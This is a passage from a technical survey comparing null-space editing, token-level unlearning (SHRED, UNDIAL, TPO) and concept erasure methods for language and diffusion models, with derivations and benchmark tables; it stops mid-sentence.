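The projection matters in LOKI. Without the projection, the choice of layers or the added dependence term, locality after 1,000 ZsRE edits was 0.20. Adding only the projection raised it to 0.85, while adding only the choice of layers raised it to 0.41. LOKI's projection blocks changes along more than nine tenths of the directions, whereas AlphaEdit's blocks changes along a few dozen, which may explain why removing the projection affects the two methods so differently.

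Eskandar and colleagues report that keeping fewer directions reduces interference, so some of the gain may come from the small number of directions rather than from their being in the null space of $W$. Repeating the test with 1,000 randomly chosen directions would help separate the two effects.

### Why ignored directions are not always safe

AlphaEdit looks for directions that the inputs do not contain, while LOKI looks for directions that the weight matrix multiplies by zero. These can differ because an input may have a component in a direction that the matrix currently multiplies by zero, and an edit can make that component affect the matrix's output.

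Take a matrix with two rows and three preserved keys, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$:

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W\begin{bmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0\\0\end{bmatrix}$$

The direction $(0,0,1)$ lies in the null space of $W$, so LOKI's constraint permits an edit along it, such as

$$\Delta=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0.5\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

For the key $(0,1,1)$, the output changes from $(0,1)$ to $(0.5,1)$. A larger edit would change it more, and the projection does not limit how much. An exact projection based on the keys would have blocked the edit, because the three keys together span every direction.

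A second edit can change the output for a key that the first edit left unchanged. LOKI recalculates the null space for each edit, and after the first edit the null space contains the direction $(-0.5,0,1)$. An edit along that direction changes the output for the key $(1,0,0)$.

Eskandar and colleagues support LOKI with a theorem stating that any direction absent from all the keys seen in training lies in the null space of $W$. Every safe direction is therefore permitted. To guarantee preservation, every permitted direction would have to be safe, and the example shows that this can fail even when the theorem holds.

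The proof also needs a strong assumption about the start of training. Gradient descent changes $W$ by adding multiples of the keys it sees, so the trained matrix has the form

$$W=W_{\text{init}}+GZ^\top$$

where the columns of $Z$ are the training keys and $G$ collects the gradients. If a direction $u$ is absent from every key, then $Z^\top u=0$ and $Wu=W_{\text{init}}u$. To conclude that $Wu=0$, the proof assumes that the initial weights are close to zero. In practice, developers start from random weights, and a random matrix of this shape has a null space of 10,240 dimensions before it has learned anything. Training procedures that steadily shrink the weights make the assumption more plausible. Adam's separate step sizes make the formula less exact.

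To apply the theorem to a finished model, Eskandar and colleagues also assume that its keys have hardly changed since training, which they call a strong assumption.

AlphaEdit's cutoff leaves about 14,300 directions in Llama 3 8B, too many to fit inside a null space of 10,240 dimensions. The theorem's conclusion is therefore false for the approximate null space that AlphaEdit uses. It holds only trivially for the exact null space, which contains only zero.

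The measured overlap gives LOKI some support. Eskandar and colleagues compared the null space of the weights with AlphaEdit's approximate null space, using a distance that combines the angles between two spaces and is zero when one lies inside the other. In layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B, the distance was between 2.40 and 3.19, compared with 3.69 to 5.01 for random spaces of the same size. Mistral 7B gave similar results. The null space of the weights avoids the directions the model uses heavily when processing text better than a random space would, but not completely. LOKI also mostly edits later layers of Llama 3, for which Eskandar and colleagues did not report the overlap.

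LOKI's protection is a tendency that training seems to produce, not a guarantee. It gives good results on some benchmarks, but LOKI's locality scores on Temporal show that it can fail early.

### A null-space method built for unlearning

Wang and colleagues designed UUE to remove knowledge rather than replace it. UUE inserts a small square matrix $U$ after the feed-forward network in several middle layers. Each $U$ starts as the identity matrix, so it has no effect at first, and the original weights stay fixed. UUE then works in three steps.

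1. Run a retention set through the model, and find the directions that the layer's outputs hardly use. The projection onto these directions is $N$.
2. For each token in the forget set, find a small addition to the layer's output $h$ that would make the unwanted answer more likely. Call the result $a$.
3. Change $U$ so that the output moves towards $-a$, away from the version that favours the unwanted answer.

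With the outputs for the forget set in the columns of $H_F$ and the vectors $a$ in the columns of $A_F$, the change is

$$\Delta U=-(UH_F+A_F)H_F^\top N\big(H_FH_F^\top N+\lambda_1I\big)^{-1}$$

UUE still requires retention data. Step 1 uses an approximate retention set that combines examples close to the target with general text from WikiText. Projected Gradient Unlearning, which also keeps updates out of directions the model uses for retained data, requires such data too. UUE uses the set only to find directions and never trains on it, so the edit is less likely to drift towards the sample.

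The next table shows the result of removing 5 per cent of TOFU's invented authors from Llama 2 7B. The last two columns measure how much of the correct answers' wording the model reproduces.

| Model | Utility | Wording of removed answers | Wording of retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.634 | 0.973 | 0.982 |
| Retrained reference | 0.561 | 0.398 | 0.980 |
| NPO | 0.533 | 0.579 | 0.654 |
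| UUE | 0.579 | 0.482 | 0.889 |

UUE came closer to the reference than NPO did, but TOFU's statistical test still distinguished UUE's model from the reference with near certainty. UUE's model also gave some incomplete or incoherent answers about removed authors.

When UUE was used to remove hazardous knowledge, the damage to other capabilities varied between models. In Zephyr 7B, UUE cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.5 to 37.0 per cent, but MMLU accuracy also fell from 60.8 to 48.7 per cent. In Yi 34B, a larger model, biology accuracy fell from 75.3 to 45.2 per cent and MMLU accuracy only from 72.6 to 71.0 per cent.

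Wang and colleagues removed the projection by replacing $N$ with the identity matrix. On a smaller model, Phi 1.5B, this made utility and retained answers much worse, so the projection contributes more here than in AlphaEdit. Raising the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered utility from 0.520 to 0.504 without improving the removal. A moderately smaller retention set did little harm, but a very small one reduced utility.

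The edit sits in a separate matrix, so anyone with the model's files can delete $U$ and recover the original model. Before releasing the weights, a developer could multiply $U$ into $W$, which gives the same outputs and leaves no separate matrix to delete.

### Which method to choose

For one batch of removals, a developer with access to general text can start with MEMIT's covariance penalty. It uses the same statistics as AlphaEdit, degrades gradually as preserved directions become more important, and outlasted AlphaEdit on Llama 3. AlphaEdit is a reasonable alternative for up to about 2,000 edits on a model where others have tested it. For longer series, BetaEdit has the best results of the three.

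FisherEdit suits a developer who has a few dozen to a thousand representative questions and little computing time. LOKI is the option for a developer who has only the weights. Anyone using LOKI should collect a few hundred varied prompts, record the original model's answers and check them after the first few edits, because LOKI does not guarantee that the answers will stay the same. UUE has the most direct evidence that it removes knowledge, but it needs a retention set that includes close neighbours of the target.

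### How failure shows over many edits

Damage usually appears first in the answers to unrelated questions, which change while the edits still succeed. In Suresh and Hariharan's study, after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, Llama 3 preferred nearly all the new facts, but its score on neighbouring facts had fallen by about 20 points. Scores on general tests and the quality of the model's writing may decline next. Finally the model collapses, and even new edits fail. A developer who checks only whether the latest edit succeeded won't notice the problem until this last stage.

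Two measurements that take little compute give earlier warning. One is the leakage $\|\Delta K_0\|$, calculated from fresh text and the total change since the original model. The other is the size of each edit. A sudden rise in edit size suggests that the penalty is too weak.

With a fixed projection, later edits can also disturb earlier ones, so an item that the developer removed first could return. Lyu and colleagues update the projection after every edit to exclude the directions that edit used. This protects earlier edits but leaves fewer directions for new ones.

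Editing methods fail much sooner on long passages than on short facts. In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited long texts one after another, and all the earlier methods they compared collapsed within 100 to 200 edits. They argue that a hard projection leaves too few directions for such edits. Their method uses a covariance penalty like MEMIT's to protect general knowledge and a projection only to protect past edits. After 500 edits, the edited model scored within 1 to 2 per cent of the original on most general tests.

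When requests arrive over time, the developer can also avoid a long series of edits by going back to the original weights and solving for all the requests at once. MEMIT's formula allows this because $K_1$ can hold the keys of many facts.

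## Using the harmless parts of the forget examples as the anchor

Null-space methods use a large body of outside text to determine what to protect, but the forget set also contains ordinary language. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TOFU. A question asks for an invented author's genre, and the answer is "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired." The model only needs to forget "Love Inspired". The name is already in the question, and the rest is grammar that the model needs for other text too.

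Gradient ascent makes every word of that answer less probable. A developer could instead suppress the last two words and hold the others at their old probabilities, using the harmless words in place of a retention set. SHRED, the method of Hu and colleagues, does this with only the forget examples.

### The four stages of SHRED

1. **Teacher pass.** Run the original model over each forget text and record its next-token distribution at every position. Leave out the opening tokens (the question, or the start of a document), because the model has too little context there and a low probability doesn't indicate a secret.
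2. **Choice of tokens.** Rank the remaining positions by the probability the model gave to the actual token. Mark the lowest fraction, $P$, as forget positions. The default is half.
3. **Altered targets.** At each forget position, set the memorised token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) to minus infinity. Its probability becomes zero, and the other probabilities scale up to fill the gap. At all other positions, keep the old distribution.
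4. **Self-distillation.** Train a copy of the model, the student, to match these targets at every position.

With $q_t$ for the target at position $t$, the student minimises

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The second stage relies on names, dates and unusual events being harder to predict than grammar and stock phrases. Tokens are ranked only against others in the same text, so a marked token may still have a high probability if the model has memorised the whole passage.

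At unmarked positions, the model is trained to match its own original output, so the loss there works like a KL loss on a retention set. This uses no outside sample, so the model can't drift towards one.

### One position, worked through

Suppose four tokens are possible at a forget position, and the original model gives the memorised one a probability of 0.6.

| Token | Old probability | Target |
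|---|---|---|
| Memorised token | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.125 |

Each remaining probability is divided by 0.4, the total left after removing the memorised token. The student starts with the old probabilities, so its starting loss is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}+0.375\ln\frac{0.375}{0.15}+0.125\ln\frac{0.125}{0.05}=\ln 2.5\approx 0.92$$

As long as the other three tokens keep their proportions, the loss is $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's current probability for the memorised token. The gradient with respect to that token's logit is $p$ for SHRED and $1-p$ for gradient ascent. As $p$ falls from 0.6 to 0.01, SHRED's gradient shrinks from 0.6 to 0.01, while gradient ascent's grows from 0.4 to 0.99. SHRED therefore barely changes the logit once the token is improbable, whereas gradient ascent keeps lowering it. In Hu and colleagues' tests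 on TOFU, utility stayed within 0.02 of its level over tens of thousands of further steps.

The starting loss of 0.92 assumes that the student's probabilities are normalised over all four tokens. In the paper's description, however, SHRED saves memory by keeping only the $K$ most probable tokens that remain after the memorised one is masked, and it normalises the student over that same list. Taken literally, this excludes the memorised token from both the target and the student's distribution. The student's other three probabilities then become 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, which already match the target, so the loss and its gradient are zero at every position and training doesn't change the model.

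Neither the paper's appendix nor Hu and colleagues' project page specifies which normalisation the experiments used. The reported models did forget, so the code presumably keeps the memorised token in the student's distribution. An outside reimplementation, *hubble-1b-shred*, avoids the problem by giving the memorised token a target probability of 0.01 instead of zero, which requires that token to be on the list. Anyone implementing SHRED should check that the loss is above zero at the first step.

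SHRED has a stronger variant for cases where paraphrases must also be removed. It also removes the most probable tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the distribution. In the example, this removes the first three tokens and assigns all the target probability to the fourth, which originally had a probability of 0.05. The starting loss rises to $\ln 20$, about 3.0. This suppresses near-synonyms of the secret, but it also trains the model to give an answer that originally had a low probability. Hu and colleagues say that a developer must test which variant suits a task.

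### Results on four benchmarks

Hu and colleagues tested SHRED on TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and Hubble. Hubble is a set of language models trained from scratch to study memorisation, and its texts to forget include biographies and book passages. The forget score measures either how probable the correct answers are or how closely the model reproduces the removed text, depending on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Forget score: original / reference / SHRED | Utility: original / reference / SHRED |
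|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 0.990 / 0.148 / 0.055 | 0.627 / 0.612 / 0.637 |
| MUSE, news | 0.584 / 0.208 / 0.202 | 0.552 / 0.550 / 0.389 |
| MUSE, Harry Potter | 0.594 / 0.289 / 0.237 | 0.669 / 0.745 / 0.519 |
| RWKU (out of 100) | 80.1 / none / 27.7 | 63.5 / none / 56.5 |
| Hubble, biographies | 1.000 / 0.119 / 0.113 | 0.501 / 0.515 / 0.512 |
| Hubble, books | 0.197 / 0.169 / 0.176 | 0.501 / 0.515 / 0.505 |

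SHRED's clearest success is on the Hubble biographies, where it came close to the retrained reference on both measures. The next best method left a forget score of 0.394. On Harry Potter, SHRED kept more utility than any other method but still lost almost a quarter of the original model's. The Hubble books are a weak test because the original model hardly reproduced them.

Hu and colleagues say that SHRED gives a better trade-off than earlier methods on all four benchmarks, but their main table doesn't support this for two of the six tests. CEU, an entropy-based method run with a retention set, forgot more and kept more utility than SHRED on RWKU (26.5 and 58.2) and on the news articles (0.180 and 0.418). Even plain gradient ascent scored better than SHRED on the news articles (0.178 and 0.431). In the original MUSE experiments, gradient ascent destroyed the model on the same articles, so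 its result depends heavily on when training stops.

SHRED did have an advantage on the news articles in a test of whether an outsider can tell that the model was trained on them. A score of zero matches the reference, and the original model scored −99.8. SHRED scored −12.2, gradient ascent −66.2 and CEU −99.6, so CEU kept nearly all the original traces of training despite its low forget score. In one test on TOFU, SHRED also resisted relearning better than NPO and RMU, another erasing method.

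### Grammar keeps its protection, neighbouring facts lose it

On TOFU, SHRED had higher composite utility than the retrained reference. The composite combines scores on questions about the retained invented authors, real authors and world facts. But the score for the retained invented authors fell substantially.

| TOFU measure | Reference | SHRED |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, retained authors | 0.99 | 0.74 |
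| Probability of the right answer, real authors | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the right answer, world facts | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Wording of answers, retained authors | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Wording of answers, real authors | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Wording of answers, world facts | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Composite utility | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to recovered older knowledge. They say that training on TOFU's invented authors had pushed out real facts, and that removing some of those authors brought the facts back. For example, the original and reference models both named the wrong author for the novel *Train to Pakistan*, but the SHRED model correctly named Khushwant Singh. The edit could also have produced the same scores by partly undoing the training on all 200 authors, including the 180 that the model should have kept.

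The probability fell from 0.99 to 0.74 because the anchor includes no facts about anyone else. It consists of the unmarked tokens of the forget examples, which are mostly grammar, common phrases and names repeated from the question. These tokens preserve how the model writes an answer. SHRED's built-in retention set therefore has poor coverage, especially of the target's neighbours. Gradient Difference, which trained on the retained authors directly, kept a probability of 0.89, and CEU kept 0.99.

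The paper reports SHRED's TOFU utility as 0.637 in the main results and 0.66 in this breakdown, without explaining the difference. The figures for the original, the reference and the two rival methods match in both places. Most likely, the breakdown describes a different SHRED run or a different point in training.

Neither figure matches the harmonic mean of its component scores, which is the stated formula. That mean is 0.33 for SHRED's six scores and 0.09 for the reference. TOFU's own scoring compares the right answer with wrong options on questions about real authors and world facts, which would give higher component scores and may explain the gap.

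### Choosing the fraction and the other settings

The fraction $P$ sets the balance between forgetting and utility. Hu and colleagues tried five values on TOFU. At 10 per cent, the model kept most of its utility but forgot little. At 100 per cent, it forgot the most and lost the most utility, because no position was left to serve as an anchor. The best trade-offs came at 50 to 75 per cent. The comparison at 100 per cent is the best evidence that the anchor works, since it removes the anchor and changes nothing else about the method.

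Smaller batches preserved utility better, down to a single example per step. Hu and colleagues suggest that averaging over many examples pushes the edit towards features the examples share, such as the general form of an answer, and damages those features everywhere. Part of the effect may arise simply because they compared batch sizes after equal numbers of steps, when a run with batches of 40 has processed 40 times as many examples as a run with batches of one.

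Storing the optimiser's running averages in 8 bits had no effect on the results and halved the memory needed. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, scored about eight points lower in utility. Over three rounds of requests to remove 1, 5 and then 10 per cent of TOFU's authors, SHRED lost 0.08 in utility, compared with about 0.15 for NPO and RMU. A run takes two to four hours on one graphics card for a model with a billion weights and 16 to 36 hours for a model with eight billion.

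### How well low probability marks the secret

Two studies have tested rules for choosing tokens against labels that mark the secret part of each TOFU answer. Both score the rules by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a rule ranks a random secret token above a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

Koh and colleagues found that ranking tokens by low probability, which is SHRED's rule, scored 66 per cent. *Learning What to Forget* used different labels and reported 67 to 68 per cent for the same rule, level with choosing nouns. So when a secret token is paired with an ordinary one, the rule ranks the ordinary token as more secret about a third of the time. TOFU may be hard for this rule. Before the edit, the model gives the right answers an average probability of 0.99, so the ranking depends on small differences between probabilities that are nearly all close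 to 1.

Koh and colleagues propose entropy instead, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens:

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})\,\log p_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})$$

Two tokens with the same probability can have very different entropies. If the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.6, the remaining 0.4 may all go to one alternative, as in a choice between two prepositions, or be spread over hundreds of possible names. Entropy beat every other rule by at least six points in one test, but in *Learning What to Forget* it did no better than low probability.

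That study's own method, ATWU, trains a small scorer that uses the model's internal signals to give each token a weight between 0 and 1. Training alternates between the scorer and the model, and the scorer learns to give low weights to tokens whose removal would hurt performance on a retention set. ATWU reached 75 per cent. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) instead picks the tokens whose predictions depend most on the targeted knowledge.

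Better selection helps less than one might expect. *Learning What to Forget* tested several methods on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using each to remove a tenth of TOFU's fictional authors, and had another language model judge the answers. The table gives the percentage forgotten minus the percentage lost on retained questions.

| Choice of tokens | Erasing loss | Net score |
|---|---|---|
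| Perfect labels | Gradient ascent | 39.5 |
| Perfect labels | Saturated ascent | 86.2 |
| No selection | Saturated ascent | 41.5 |
| Entropy | Gradient ascent | 39.4 |
| ATWU | Saturated ascent, modified | 78.1 |

Saturated ascent multiplies the usual $\log p$ term by a power of the token's probability, which gives $p^{\beta}\log p$. This has a minimum at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$, so minimising it doesn't push the probability below that value. With plain gradient ascent, selecting tokens with perfect labels scored no better than selecting them by entropy, and slightly worse than saturated ascent without selection. Each result comes from a single run, and every method in the comparison also trained on a retention set.

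SHRED wasn't in this comparison, but the result suggests why it can work with a mediocre selection rule. Its loss is bounded below, so the only damage from wrongly marking a token is that the next most plausible token takes its place.

### UNDIAL and gentler targets

UNDIAL is SHRED's closest relative. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, subtract a fixed number $\gamma$ from the memorised token's logit at every position and train the model to match the result, without a retention set. A token with probability $p$ gets the target

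$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{-\gamma}}{p\,e^{-\gamma}+1-p}$$

With $\gamma=3$, a probability of 0.6 falls to 0.07, but a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.83. Strongly memorised text therefore needs a large $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, UNDIAL approaches SHRED with every position marked.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-Neo, an older open model, using passages known to be extractable from it. The next table covers the version with 125 million weights. Extraction measures how much of a passage the model reproduces, and text quality is the MAUVE score, which compares generated text with human text.

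| Method | Extraction | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| NPO, mild | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| NPO, strong | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |

NPO and UNDIAL perform about equally for mild edits. For stronger edits, NPO collapses, while UNDIAL loses over a third of its text quality. UNDIAL's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests barely changed, from 0.503 to 0.499, so a developer who looked only at such tests would miss the decline in text quality.

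FUNDIAL, a variant of UNDIAL, applies the loss only to nouns and names, which a grammar parser finds. It gave a better trade-off than UNDIAL in Dong and colleagues' tests, though they call the rule a simplification that may miss the sensitive information. Koh and colleagues object that the rule ignores context and marks words such as "author" that only repeat the question. *Unilogit* (2025) drops $\gamma$ and lowers the memorised token's probability to what it would be if all tokens were equally likely, and reports better results than UNDIAL and NPO.

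Wang, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility*, choose which tokens to lower by training a copy of the model further on the forget set. Tokens whose logits rise in the copy are presumably tied to the unwanted material. With $l$ for the original logits and $l_{\text{aug}}$ for the copy's, the target logits are

$$l-\alpha\max(0,\;l_{\text{aug}}-l)$$

This resembles Ji and colleagues' subtraction of an assistant model's scores, but here the student is trained on the result, so the change is in the weights. After a tenth of TOFU's fictitious authors were removed without a retention set, the model passed the benchmark's test of similarity to the retrained reference. Its average accuracy on general tests fell from 58.3 to 57.3 per cent, whereas gradient ascent lowered it to 53.6 per cent.

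Wang and colleagues also ran each method with a retention set, which often improved forgetting in large removals. They suggest that the set preserves the answer templates and so forces the erasure onto specific content. If that is right, the harmless tokens provide much of a retention set's benefit on TOFU.

### Selection with assistants or labels

Selective Unlearning, from *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025), compares two assistant models to find the tokens to remove. In one version, one assistant learns from all the data and the other from only the retained data. If the two give a token clearly different probabilities, the token probably carries information unique to the forget set. The erasing loss covers a window of five tokens around it to remove the rest of the phrase too. The assistants can be language models or simple tables of word sequences,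 which take up about 20 megabytes.

Selective Unlearning needs retained data both to train an assistant model and for the edit itself. The edit combines gradient ascent on the chosen tokens with ordinary training on the whole retention set. Selecting tokens brought modest gains. On MUSE's news articles, Wan and colleagues report a utility of 0.20, compared with 0.17 for the same edit without selection and 0.55 for the original model.

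The method in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, by Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, asks ChatGPT to label each word as unwanted or general. Alternatively, it hides each word in turn from DistilBERT, a small language model, and counts the word as general if DistilBERT guesses it correctly.

Zhou and colleagues found that leaving the harmless words out of the unlearning loss doesn't protect them. Ordinary NPO cut a model's TOFU utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Restricting NPO to the unwanted words still reduced utility by 74 per cent. The harmless words also became less probable, even though the loss no longer included them, because the same weights produce both kinds of word. Utility fell much more slowly when they also trained the model on the harmless words, which supports including the unmarked positions in the loss, as SHRED does.

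The full method, TPO, combines that training with a loss that lowers the raw logits of the unwanted words. In principle, this loss can fall without any forgetting, because lowering every logit at a position by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The basic form of TPO needs only the forget set. It worked well on TOFU but failed on MUSE, where utility was zero for both the news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Adding a retention set raised utility to 43.7 and 42.1 out of 100. SHRED kept comparable or higher utility on MUSE without a retention set, although the two papers don't use identical scoring. One likely reason is that TPO anchors the model by training it towards the actual general words of the forget text, whereas SHRED preserves the model's whole distribution at those positions.

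| Method | Tokens it suppresses | Use of the other tokens | Separate retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRED | The least probable half | Held at the old distribution | None |
| UNDIAL | All | None left | None |
| FUNDIAL | Nouns and names | Ignored | None |
| Selective Unlearning | Those on which two assistants differ, with their neighbours | Ignored | To choose tokens and during the edit |
| TPO | Words labelled as unwanted | Trained on as ordinary text | Optional, but needed on MUSE |
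| ATWU | Those a learned scorer selects | Low weight | During the edit |

### Removing a whole field

Token selection can suppress only what appears in the forget text. This limits SHRED on WMDP, whose documents cover only a small share of the cybersecurity questions. Hu and colleagues searched the documents for keywords from the correct answers and found at least one match for 92.9 per cent of the biology questions but only 46.1 per cent of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the cybersecurity matches were coincidences.

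SHRED lowered Zephyr 7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by only about three to five points, unless the learning rate was so high that the MMLU score collapsed. The SHRED paper treats WMDP as outside the method's scope. It doesn't report a run on biology, where the overlap is greater and SHRED might do better.

### When token selection fails

SHRED's rule misses secrets that the model can easily predict. A common first name or a round number can have a high probability even in a private record. The later pieces of a rare word are also easy to predict. In Koh and colleagues' example of a father who is an optometrist, entropy marks the piece "Opt" because the rest of the word is highly predictable after it. If an edit suppresses only the first piece, the model may still be able to finish the word when a prompt supplies that piece.

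Failing to mark a sensitive token does more harm in SHRED than in UNDIAL, because SHRED treats each unmarked token as part of the anchor and preserves its probability. SHRED therefore trains the model to keep any sensitive word that falls in the more predictable half of a text.

A secret can also lie in a combination of ordinary words. No word in "The mayor is the patient in room four" is rare or private. SHRED might mark "four", which would make the model less likely to complete the sentence. But the answer to "Who is in room four?" is "the mayor", which comes at the start of the sentence, where SHRED marks nothing. Word-by-word labels have the same problem, because the sensitive information is the link between the words.

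The opposite error is to mark harmless text. Since $P$ is a fixed share, SHRED marks half the tokens of every example, even if the example contains only one secret word. Spelling mistakes, technical terms and unusual phrasing are likely to be marked because they have low probabilities.

Token weights also give little control over whole answers. Koh and colleagues point out that a small change in an early token can make the rest of a generated text diverge, so suppressing tokens correctly at each position of the forget text doesn't guarantee a sensible answer.

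A developer can find many of these errors before training by printing the marked tokens for a few dozen examples. If the rule misses a secret, the developer can mark it by hand, including every piece of a name. For secrets that depend on a link between words, the forget set should state the fact in several word orders, so each part comes late in at least one sentence and can be marked there.

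## Letting the model select or generate what to protect

Protecting the harmless words in a forget set preserves grammar but not facts about other people. A developer can get a broader range of examples from the model itself, either by measuring which other concepts an edit disturbs or by generating samples before the edit. Neither method requires a curated retention set, although someone still has to choose the words to search or the prompts to sample. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and intercept requests for the unwanted material.

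### Protecting what the edit harms most

Many methods for erasing concepts from image generators try to preserve everything else by holding the model's output constant for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. Bui and colleagues found that protecting neutral prompts does little good because erasure hardly affects them. For example, erasing "nudity" barely changed the output for "a photo".

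Their method, adversarial preservation, searches at each training step for the concept $c_a$ that the edit has disturbed most, and protects that one:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{c_a\in\mathcal R}\;\Big[\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid\tilde c)\big\|_2^2+\lambda\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c_a)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid c_a)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The first term maps the erased concept $c_e$ to a neutral prompt $\tilde c$. The second measures how far the model's prediction for $c_a$ has moved. The candidate pool $\mathcal R$ usually contains the 100 words closest to the erased concept in a list of 3,000 common English words. Each training step has two parts.

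1. Give every word in the pool a weight, and adjust the weights by gradient ascent to increase the second term. A mathematical device called Gumbel-Softmax then turns the weights into a choice close to a single word.
2. Update the model to reduce both terms for that word.

The two-weight model shows the effect of minimising the worst damage. The smallest edit changes the output for $(0.6,0.8)$ by 0.6, and holding that output fixed changes the one for $(0,1)$ by 0.75. Minimising the larger of the two changes gives $w_2=4/3$, which changes both outputs by 0.33. This reduces the worst damage, but neither output is preserved exactly.

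Bui and colleagues tested the method by erasing five of ten object classes from Stable Diffusion at once. For the classes they kept, a classifier's top five guesses included the correct object in 79.9 per cent of images, compared with 97.6 per cent before the edit. Three earlier methods, CA, ESD and UCE, scored 66.5, 56.1 and 49.5 per cent. These methods differ in more than their anchors, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the search alone. A more controlled test erased "garbage truck" and varied only the protected concept. Protecting "road" preserved other concepts better than protecting an empty prompt, and protecting the concepts chosen by the search preserved them best.

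### What the search can miss

The search protects only words in its pool, and the pool depends on similarity between text representations. Bui and colleagues' measurements show that this similarity predicts damage poorly. Of the concepts they compared with "nudity", only "naked" was closer than the empty prompt, yet the empty prompt changed least. A concept that looks like the target but has an unrelated name may therefore never enter the pool.

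The pool can also contain material that the developer wants to remove. The pool for "nudity" includes "naked", "sex" and "breast", and protecting any of these would work against the edit. The edit still reduced the share of test images in which a detector found exposed body parts from 16.7 to 3.6 per cent, while ESD reduced it to 5.3 per cent.

More search steps can give worse results. Going from two to eight cut the share of kept objects that the classifier ranked first from 63.8 to 54.1 per cent. The chosen words can also be hard to interpret. During one erasure of "garbage truck", the protected word changed from "truck" to "title", then "morning", then "great". Bui and colleagues point out that the images changed smoothly, so the search may have been following a visual feature rather than a word's meaning. A developer should therefore look at images from the protected prompts as well as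 the words.

On one A100 graphics card, an edit took under an hour for most concepts and under six hours for "nudity", which requires changing more of the model.

### Choosing what the erased concept becomes

Adversarial preservation still maps every erased concept to the same neutral prompt. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested other targets on 25 objects in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles.

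- A synonym caused the least damage to other concepts but barely erased the target.
- A close relative preserved other concepts best. For example, they mapped "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel", another breed of dog.
- A general term, such as "dog", still damaged related concepts and sometimes erased less.
- An unrelated concept did about as much damage as an empty prompt.

Erasing an object mostly damaged other objects in the same group. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which got worse whichever object was erased. Stable Diffusion drew both unreliably even before any erasure, so weakly learned concepts may be especially fragile.

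Their method, AGE, automates the choice by using the same concept $c_t$ as the target and the anchor:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{c_t}\;\Big[\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid c_t)\big\|_2^2+\lambda\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c_t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid c_t)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Maximising the first term steers the search away from synonyms, and maximising the second steers it towards concepts that the edit disturbs. The result can be a mixture of several concepts. (AEGIS also learns its target, but mainly to resist attacks.)

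On the same five-class erasures, AGE kept 95.6 per cent of the other objects recognisable, compared with 79.9 per cent for adversarial preservation, and erased about as well. But AGE searched a list of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the test objects also came from ImageNet. The next table compares vocabularies on what appears to be a single set of five erased classes, and both columns use the classifier's top five guesses.

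| Method and vocabulary | Erased objects absent | Kept objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial preservation, common English words | 95.6% | 83.0% |
| Adversarial preservation, CLIP's tokens | 94.8% | 87.2% |
| AGE, common English words | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| AGE, CLIP's tokens | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| AGE, ImageNet classes | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| AGE, list written by ChatGPT | 41.8% | 96.5% |

With the same vocabulary, AGE preserved only slightly more than the older method and erased less, so most of its advantage seems to come from the ImageNet list. ChatGPT's list, by contrast, included "chapel" and "shrine" as targets for "church", and these were so close to "church" that churches remained in the images.

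The vocabulary matters even more in large removals. When Bui and colleagues erased 25 objects at once, AGE with a vocabulary of common English words scored 80.2 per cent on erasure and 73.9 on preservation, only slightly better than ESD's 78.3 and 72.1. With ImageNet classes as the vocabulary, preservation rose to 91.8 per cent but erasure fell to 65.6.

### Protecting the parent concept

Erasing many members of a category can damage the whole category. For example, a model may draw people badly after dozens of celebrities are erased from it. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to group the erased concepts under parent concepts such as "person" or "bird", and then protects the parents.

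Their method, SuPLoRA, adds a product of two small matrices, $AB$, to a weight matrix $W$. It fixes $B$ so that its rows are at right angles to the main directions of the parent's text representations, and trains only $A$. For a representation $h$ along those directions, $Bh=0$, so

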